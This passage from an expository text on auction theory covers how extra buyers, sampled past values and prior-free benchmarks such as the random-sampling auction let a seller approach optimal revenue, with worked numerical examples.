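For the running example's optimal menu, the buyer's average gain is 0.255 and the average unsold value is 0.196, so w averages 0.745. The variation of w is 0.086, well below the average unsold value. The lower of two draws of w averages 0.659, between the menu's 0.549 and the auction's 0.767.

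### When one extra buyer is too few

For independent items that are not regular, Huang bounds REV by the two-buyer revenue plus a correction. The correction is twice the area between each item's revenue curve and its ironed version, summed over the items. The seller therefore loses only a little revenue when the items are slightly irregular. For the highly irregular item worth 1,000 with probability 1/1,000, the correction is 0.999 and the two-buyer revenue is 0.001, which add up to exactly its REV of 1.

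More competition closes this gap slowly, even for a seller who knows the distribution and sets the best reserves. Huang's example, like the earlier sales that defeat both simple options, combines a large group of items whose total value is predictable with items that are rarely worth a lot. If the seller must treat all items the same way, the number of buyers she needs to match what she could earn from one buyer by bundling only the first group grows like the logarithm of m. *99% Revenue with Constant Enhanced Competition* (2021) reports a result of Michal Feldman, Ophir Friedler and Aviad Rubinstein that, for any chosen share of the revenue below 100%, such as 99%, a fixed number of buyers is enough to recover that share, however many items there are.

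When item values are correlated, separate and bundle auctions can fail to match the optimal revenue from one buyer, no matter how many buyers are added. With k buyers, each auction earns at most k times what the same kind of sale earns from one buyer. Eden and colleagues point out that, for Hart and Nisan's two-item distributions, this is less than the optimum for every finite k. In the earlier example with five correlated types, the lottery menu earns 2.5 from one buyer, while a bundle auction with two buyers earns 1.09.

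Those distributions need rare, very high values. Beyhaghi and colleagues proved that if each item's own distribution has a monotone hazard rate, separate second-price auctions with four buyers earn at least one buyer's average total value for the items. The worst case is an exponential distribution. When its mean is 1, the second-highest of four values averages 1.083, and the second-highest of three averages 0.833. For uniform values, three buyers are enough. These results hold for any correlation between the items, which does not affect the auctions' revenue, just as it does not affect revenue from separate prices.

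Huang's theorem also starts from a single buyer. With two or more original buyers, Beyhaghi and colleagues found that a bundle auction may need exponentially many extra buyers, even when item values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With many items and two buyers, an optimal seller can collect almost the higher of the two buyers' values for each item, which averages 2/3. The seller charges each buyer an entry fee slightly below that buyer's expected gain from the auctions, then sells each item in a second-price auction. A bundle goes to one buyer, whose values nearly always average close to 1/2. With 1,000 items, the chance that a given buyer's values average 0.6 or more is at most one in 485 million. Separate second-price auctions reach an average of 2/3 per item with five buyers, because that is the average of the second-highest of five uniform values. Huang leaves open which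 simple auction would work for several original buyers in general.

### What an extra buyer costs

Bulow and Klemperer concluded that a seller often gains more by expanding her market than by collecting the information an optimal mechanism requires. They applied this to company takeovers. In 1993 the board of Paramount agreed to sell the company to Viacom on terms that discouraged a rival bidder, QVC. The board argued that excluding other bidders had let it negotiate a higher price. The Delaware courts sided with QVC, and Bulow and Klemperer's analysis supports that decision.

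The theorem requires the extra buyer to be as promising as the others. Bulow and Klemperer note that if she has any use for the item only with probability p, she is worth only p times as much to the auction. If the one existing buyer's value is uniform on [0,1], the auction then earns p/3 on average, so it beats the best fixed price, which earns 1/4, only if p is above 3/4.

The theorem also assumes that the seller can add a buyer at no cost. *Does a Seller Really Want Another Bidder?*, one of several works on the cost of attracting her, objects that the 1996 model does not explain how the seller does so, although in many markets buyers decide whether to compete by what they expect to gain. In the running example, a second buyer raises revenue from 0.549 to 0.767, so a seller should pay at most 0.218 to bring her in. She expects to gain 7/30, or about 0.233, from the bundle auction and would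 stay away if preparing a bid cost more.

Entry costs can also favour simple auctions. Bulow and Klemperer noted in 1996 that dropping the reserve price may draw in buyers for whom bidding is costly. Their 2009 paper, *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?*, compares an ordinary auction with a sale in which potential buyers decide one after another whether to enter. The sequential sale is more efficient, but early buyers can make high bids that scare off later ones. The auction attracts more entry and usually earns the seller more.

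A seller choosing between adding a second buyer and learning the distribution should add the buyer, but a seller who already has two buyers still gains from learning the distribution. In the running example with two buyers, the best auction that Wang and colleagues' neural network found for the uniform prior earns at least 0.876, 14% more than the bundle auction.

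## Other bids or past sales in place of a distribution

A seller who does not know the distribution can still use other people's bids, in the same sale or earlier ones, to learn what a buyer might pay.

A seller can use bids from the same sale to set prices even if the values follow no distribution. In *Competitive Auctions*, Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues study a seller with unlimited copies of one item, such as a downloadable film, and buyers who want one copy each. The seller assumes nothing about the bids and wants a good share of the available revenue whatever the bids are. In this setting an auction is truthful if and only if each buyer's price, which may be random, depends on the other buyers' bids and not on her own, and she gets a copy if her bid reaches that price.

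### Why the seller needs a benchmark

No truthful auction earns the most on every list of bids. For any one list, Goldberg and colleagues can construct an auction that collects every buyer's full value, but it earns very little on most other lists. The seller therefore has to decide how much revenue counts as good on each list, a figure computer scientists call a *benchmark*.

The sum of all the values is too high a benchmark for an auction's revenue. Suppose there are 1,000 buyers and the kth highest value is 1,000/k. The values add up to about 7,485, but no single price earns more than 1,000. Hartline, Johnsen and Li (2020), in *Benchmark Design and Prior-independent Optimization*, note that a benchmark this high cannot distinguish good auctions from crude ones, such as a price drawn at random from the powers of two.

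A more natural benchmark is the most revenue a single price could have earned from the buyers on the list. If their values are independent draws from one distribution, the optimal sale posts the same price to everyone, and the best price in hindsight earns at least as much on average. An auction that earns at least a quarter of this benchmark on every list therefore earns, on average, at least a quarter of the optimum under every such distribution. Leonardi and Roughgarden call this way of choosing a benchmark a "Bayesian thought experiment" in *Prior-Free Auctions with Ordered Bidders*.

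Even this benchmark is out of reach when one buyer values the item far more than all the others. Suppose her value is h and the seller wants at least 10% of it. Prices at or below h/20 bring in at most 5% of h, so the seller must charge a price above h/20 and no higher than h at least 5% of the time. But her price cannot depend on h, which might be 20, 400, 8,000 or any higher power of 20. Each of these values requires a separate 5% of the probability, so the seller can meet the target for at most 20 of them.

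Goldberg and colleagues therefore require the benchmark price to sell at least two copies:

F⁽²⁾ = the largest value of k × (kth highest bid), for k = 2 or more.

If the bids are 10, 8, 6 and 2, a price of 8 earns 16, a price of 6 earns 18 and a price of 2 earns 8, so F⁽²⁾ is 18.

### Pricing each half from the other half

The obvious rule charges each buyer the price that would earn the most from all the others. It works well on most lists of bids but can fail badly. Suppose 10 buyers bid 10 and 90 buyers bid 1, so that charging everyone 10 or charging everyone 1 would earn 100. For a buyer who bids 10, a price of 1 would earn 99 from the others and a price of 10 would earn only 90, so she pays 1. For a buyer who bids 1, a price of 10 would earn 100 from the others and a price of 1 would earn only 99, so she is offered a price of 10 and buys nothing. The seller earns 10 in total, 1 from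 each of the high bidders.

Every rule that treats buyers alike and does not randomize has this weakness. Suppose each of 100 buyers bids 1 or 100. Under such a rule, a buyer's price depends only on how many of her rivals bid 100. If the price is above 1 when no rival bids 100, the seller earns nothing when everyone bids 1. Otherwise, let k be the largest number of rivals bidding 100 at which the price is at most 1. If k + 1 buyers bid 100, each of them pays at most 1, and the others face a price above 1 and don't buy. The seller then earns at most k + 1, which is no more than 1% of F⁽²⁾.

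The *random-sampling auction* avoids this by dividing the buyers into two groups, with a coin toss for each buyer. It finds the best single price for each group and offers it to the other group. For the bids 10, 8, 6 and 2, there are eight equally likely ways to divide the buyers.

| Group A | Group B | Price for B, from A's bids | Price for A, from B's bids | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6, 2 | Nobody | 6 | 0 | 0 |
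| 10 | 8, 6, 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 10, 6, 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 6 | 10, 8, 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 10, 8, 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 10, 8 | 6, 2 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 10, 6 | 8, 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 10, 2 | 8, 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Average revenue is 8.75, or 49% of the benchmark. The auction does worse when two buyers bid almost the same large amount and the other bids are negligible. Half the time the two land in the same group and the seller earns almost nothing. Otherwise the higher bidder pays the lower one's bid. The seller therefore averages a quarter of F⁽²⁾. Researchers conjecture that this is the worst case. *Auctions with Price Predictions* (Prasad, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the best proven guarantee as 1/4.68, or about 21%. If all values lie in a fixed range, the share approaches 100% as the number of buyers grows.

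A variation has a guarantee of exactly a quarter of the benchmark. The seller again divides the buyers at random and works out the most that a single price could earn from each group. She then tries to raise each group's figure from the other group, splitting it equally among as many members as are willing to pay. The group with the higher figure can always raise the lower one, so revenue is at least the lower figure. If the benchmark sells to eight buyers at a price p, and three of them are in one group and five in the other, the groups could earn at least 3p and 5p, so the auction earns at least 3p. If the benchmark sells to two buyers, they are in different groups half the time, so the auction earns at least p/2 on average, a quarter of 2p. If it sells to three, each group has at least one of them three quarters of the time, so the auction earns at least 3p/4 on average, again a quarter.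 The guaranteed share rises towards a half as the benchmark sells to more buyers. On the list of four bids, however, this auction averages only 6.25.

### The best possible share

To limit what any auction can guarantee, Goldberg and colleagues draw each value independently from a distribution in which it exceeds x with probability 1/x, for every x ≥ 1. Every price of 1 or more then earns 1 per buyer on average, so with n buyers no truthful auction earns more than n. With two buyers, the lower value averages 2, so F⁽²⁾ averages 4. Some list must therefore hold the auction to half of the benchmark or less. For n buyers the ratio of the benchmark to the auction's revenue is at least

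λₙ = 1 − Σ (−1/n)^(i−1) × i/(i−1) × C(n−1, i−1), summed over i from 2 to n,

where C(n−1, i−1) is the number of ways to choose i − 1 things from n − 1. This is 2 for two buyers and 13/6 for three, and it rises towards about 2.42.

Chen, Gravin and Lu (2014) proved in *Optimal Competitive Auctions* that some truthful auction achieves this ratio for every number of buyers. A seller with many buyers can therefore guarantee about 41% of F⁽²⁾ but no more. With two buyers, the optimal auction offers each the other's bid. With more than two, the proof shows that suitable random prices exist but gives no usable formula for them, and Prasad and colleagues suggest that a seller may prefer one of the simpler auctions in practice.

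The 41% figure depends on the benchmark. Another benchmark is the best auction that fixes the number of copies in advance and charges every winner the highest losing bid. With many buyers, the largest share of that auction's revenue the seller can guarantee is 1/(e − 1), or about 58%.

A benchmark is valid if its average is at least the optimal revenue under every distribution the seller considers possible. Hartline and colleagues look for the valid benchmark that an auction can match most closely. They start from the best prior-independent auction for those distributions. If that auction guarantees half of the optimum, for instance, twice its revenue is a valid benchmark, and the auction earns exactly half of that benchmark on every list. No valid benchmark allows a better ratio. Choosing the benchmark this way therefore adds no protection beyond that of prior-independent design, although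 a looser benchmark may.

### Why several items are harder

The thought experiment produces a short list of candidates when there is one item, because every distribution has an optimal mechanism that sets a single price. But with several different items, almost any menu is optimal for some distribution, and the best menu chosen after seeing the buyers' values may collect every buyer's full value.

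For example, suppose a shop has 256 items on 16 shelves of 16. Each buyer wants one particular item from each shelf, and no two buyers have more than eight wanted items in common. Each buyer values her 16 items at a total of either 1 or 2, with equal probability. In hindsight, the seller can offer each buyer's set at her full value for it. Nobody gains by taking another buyer's set, because it is worth at most half as much to her as her own, so at most 1, and it costs at least 1. The seller collects 1.5 per buyer on average.

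No truthful auction can do this, because the other bids give no information about whether a particular buyer values her set at 1 or 2. Any price for that set earns at most 1 on average, so the seller gets at most two thirds of the benchmark. With a wider range of values and sets that overlap less, the seller's share can be as small as we like.

The benchmark must therefore be the best menu from a limited class, such as menus with one price per item. Balcan and Blum, in *Mechanism Design, Machine Learning, and Pricing Problems*, summarize their work with Jason Hartline and Yishay Mansour on this problem. The seller again divides the buyers at random, finds the best prices for each group and offers them to the other. The buyers' preferences can be arbitrarily complex. If every buyer values the full set of n items at between 1 and h, a number of buyers proportional to hn/ε² is enough for the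 seller's revenue to come within a factor of 1 + ε of the revenue from the best item prices, with high probability. Tripling the number of items triples the number of buyers needed, and reducing the loss from 10% to 1% requires a hundred times as many.

The difficulty is overfitting. A more flexible class of menus can fit one group's bids more closely, but partly by fitting chance patterns that the other group's bids do not share. Balcan and Blum suggest choosing the menu's complexity based on the number of buyers.

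The same difficulty arises with one item if the seller can tell buyers apart and each may have her own distribution. In hindsight, the best price for each buyer is then her own value. Leonardi and Roughgarden conclude that the seller needs some public information about how the buyers differ. In their model, she knows a ranking of the buyers from likely highest value to likely lowest, and the benchmark allows only prices that never rise as one moves down the ranking.

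When a single number describes each buyer, there is a natural benchmark even if supply is limited. *Envy Freedom and Prior-free Mechanism Design*, by Devanur, Hartline and Yan, uses the highest revenue from any outcome in which no buyer would prefer another buyer's allocation and payment. Every list of values has a best outcome of this kind, although no truthful mechanism is best on every list.

### One past value as a price

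A seller with a single buyer has no other bids to use, but she may have records of earlier buyers. Suppose she knows one earlier buyer's value for an item and charges the new buyer that amount. *Revenue Maximization with a Single Sample* (Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan, 2014) compares this with a second-price auction between two buyers. Each buyer in the auction faces the other's value as a price and provides half of the revenue, so the sampled price earns half as much as the auction. For a regular distribution, Bulow and Klemperer's theorem implies that the sampled price earns at least half as much as the best price. If the value is uniform between 0 and 1, the sampled price earns 1/6 and the best price earns 1/4.

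A direct proof uses the revenue curve, which plots expected revenue against the probability of sale. A price drawn from the buyer's own distribution is equally likely to have any probability of sale, so its average revenue is the area under the curve. For a regular distribution the curve is concave, so this area is at least that of a triangle with the same peak, which is half the best possible revenue. The curve is almost exactly a triangle when the buyer's value is at least v with probability 1/(v + 1), up to a very high limit, so this rule can't guarantee more than half.

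The comparison with an auction works just as well for the grand bundle. Suppose the seller charges the new buyer what all the items together were worth to one earlier buyer. She earns half the revenue of a two-buyer bundle auction, and for independent regular items that auction earns at least REV, as Huang proved. One past total is therefore enough to secure

revenue ≥ REV/2

for any number of such items. In the running example the two-buyer auction earns 23/30, so the sampled price earns 23/60, or about 0.383. This is 70% of the 0.549 that a seller who knew the distribution could earn. Separate sampled prices earn less, 1/3 in total. The regret-minimizing random prices earn a little more, 0.400, but the seller can set them only if she knows that each value is at most 1.

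The seller needs to know the earlier buyer's value. A record of a purchase is not enough, because a sale at a price of 0.5 shows only that the value was at least 0.5. Truthful bids from an earlier auction would provide the value itself.

Before Huang's theorem, sampling a bundle price was harder to justify, because the sum of regular values need not be regular and the triangle argument can fail. Goldner and Karlin solved this with the core and tail argument in *A Prior-Independent Revenue-Maximizing Auction for Multiple Additive Bidders*. Their seller tosses a coin and charges either a sampled price for each item or a sampled price for the bundle. Bundling matters only when the ordinary values have a large average total C, and both the sampled total and the buyer's total then reach 2C/5 at least 42% of the time. In half of these cases the buyer's total is at least as high as the sampled total,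 so she buys the bundle and pays at least 2C/5. The bundle price therefore earns more than C/12, and the whole mechanism earns at least 1/24 of REV. Huang's theorem raises this guarantee to half of REV and makes the separate prices unnecessary.

### Several buyers with unknown distributions

With several buyers, the seller can use one buyer's bid as the sample. Dhangwatnotai and colleagues let the seller group buyers by what she can observe, for example into bargain hunters, typical buyers and aggressive buyers on eBay. Buyers in the same group have values drawn from the same unknown distribution. The seller picks one buyer at random from each group and uses that buyer's bid as a reserve price for the rest. Every group needs at least two members. If a buyer is unlike all the others, the seller has the same problem as with the lone high bid, since nothing indicates how much to charge that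 buyer.

Goldner and Karlin extend this to additive buyers with several different items. The seller randomly chooses whether to add an entry fee to separate second-price auctions for the items. A buyer's fee is what a sample buyer, drawn from the same distributions, would have gained in those auctions against the same rivals.

Suppose a buyer has type (0.9, 0.7), her only rival has type (0.4, 0.5) and the sampled type is (0.8, 0.6). The fee is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Before the fee, the buyer would gain 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so she pays the fee and then 0.9 for both items. The seller earns 1.4, compared with 0.9 from second-price auctions alone.

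If all values are independent and regular, this guarantees at least 1/201 of the best Bayesian auction's revenue when the seller has a separate sample for every buyer. When she must use some of the buyers as samples, the guarantee is (1 − 1/n)/1161, where n is the size of the smallest group. These shares are tiny because the proof multiplies the worst-case losses of several steps, and they are a poor guide to what the auction would earn in a typical sale.

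*Prior-Independent Multi-parameter Mechanism Design* (Devanur, Hartline and colleagues, 2011) gave the first auction of this kind for buyers who each want only one of several different items. It too guarantees a fixed share of the optimum under regular distributions.

### How many past buyers it takes to earn nearly everything

Data from one past buyer is enough to earn half of REV, but a seller who wants 99% needs more. The amount needed depends mainly on whether the items' values are independent.

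Yannai Gonczarowski and Matthew Weinberg proved in 2018 that, for independent items with bounded values, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimal revenue grows only polynomially with the numbers of items and buyers and with 1/ε. Independence helps because the seller can estimate each item's distribution separately instead of estimating the far larger joint distribution. The learned mechanism is exactly truthful with one buyer, but when there are several, they may gain slightly by lying.

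*Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* showed that the number of samples a seller needs can grow exponentially with the number of items if their values can be correlated in any way. The shop with 256 items can offer more than 68 billion sets of 16 items, no two of which share more than eight. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to want any of these sets, and a single coin toss for each set has fixed whether it is worth 1 or 2 to every buyer who wants it. A seller who knows the distribution earns about 1.5 per buyer. A seller with records of a million past buyers almost certainly has no record of anyone who wanted the same set as the next buyer, so she earns about 1 at most.

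In 2020, Johannes Brustle, Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis studied intermediate cases, where the correlation is described by a network in which each item's value depends directly on only a few others. The number of samples needed then grows polynomially with the number of items and exponentially only with how many others each value depends on directly.

### Data and computing time

Collecting enough data and computing the best menu from it are separate problems. If item values are independent, a seller needs data on few past buyers to learn the distribution, but finding the exact optimal menu for it is #P-hard. If values can be arbitrarily correlated, she can quickly find the best menu for her recorded buyers, using a linear program with only one set of variables per recorded type, but that menu may be nearly useless for the next buyer.

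Finding the best item prices for a group of buyers is often NP-hard, so a seller using Balcan and Blum's method may have to settle for an approximate algorithm. If that algorithm guarantees half of the best revenue, the auction guarantees almost half, provided there are enough buyers.

Simple menus reduce both the data and the computation a seller needs. A seller of 30 independent items who considers only separate prices and a bundle price has 31 numbers to learn. Computing the best bundle price from the items' distributions is #P-hard, but if she has records of 1,000 past buyers' total values for the items, she can try each total as a price and keep the one that would have earned the most. According to *Learning Multi-item Auctions with (or without) Samples* (2017), simple auctions also guarantee a fixed share of the highest possible revenue with several buyers whose values are independent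 across items, even if an extra item is worth less to a buyer who already has others.

### When the estimate is wrong

Any distribution that a seller estimates from data is slightly wrong. Even tiny errors can be costly, because a buyer who is nearly indifferent between an expensive offer and a cheap one may switch to the cheap one. Brustle and colleagues proved that the seller can always adjust her mechanism so that small errors cost her little. With several buyers, the adjusted mechanism may let them gain slightly by lying.

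With one buyer, a small discount is enough. Suppose the seller designed her menu for a type x, who would take an allocation q at a price s. The actual type is y, and d is the difference between x and y added up over the items. The seller cuts every price by 1%, and the buyer takes an offer with allocation q′ and original price s′. Two inequalities describe the choices:

q · x − s ≥ q′ · x − s′ (type x preferred her own offer at the original prices), and

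q′ · y − 0.99s′ ≥ q · y − 0.99s (type y prefers the offer she takes at the reduced prices).

Adding them gives 0.01(s − s′) ≤ (q′ − q) · (y − x) ≤ d, so s′ is at least s − 100d. Hart and Nisan used the same kind of discount when they rounded long menus into short ones.

If a seller uses the running example's optimal menu and every buyer's type differs by at most 0.0001 in total from the type she expected, then after the discount she earns at least 0.99 × (0.549 − 0.01), or about 0.534. The reverse argument shows that the optimum for the actual types is at most 0.565. The seller who charged 900 instead of 1,000 for one of the correlated-value lotteries protected herself in the same way.

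Past sales can also be a very poor guide, for instance when demand has changed. A seller with unlimited copies of one item can then combine old data with current bids. In the auction of Prasad and colleagues, she has a prediction of the best single price and posts that price with probability α. Otherwise, she runs the best auction that uses only the current bids. Her expected revenue is at least a share α of the best single price's revenue if the prediction is right, and at least a share (1 − α)/λₙ of F⁽²⁾ however wrong it is. With many buyers and α = 1/2, these shares are 50% and about 21%.

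Prasad and colleagues proved that no truthful auction can improve one of these guarantees without weakening the other. Any truthful auction that earns a share c when the prediction is right and a share r whatever happens must satisfy c + λₙr ≤ 1. This is again because each buyer faces a random price whose probabilities add up to 1, so the more probability the seller puts near the predicted price, the less she can put on other prices to protect herself if the prediction is wrong.
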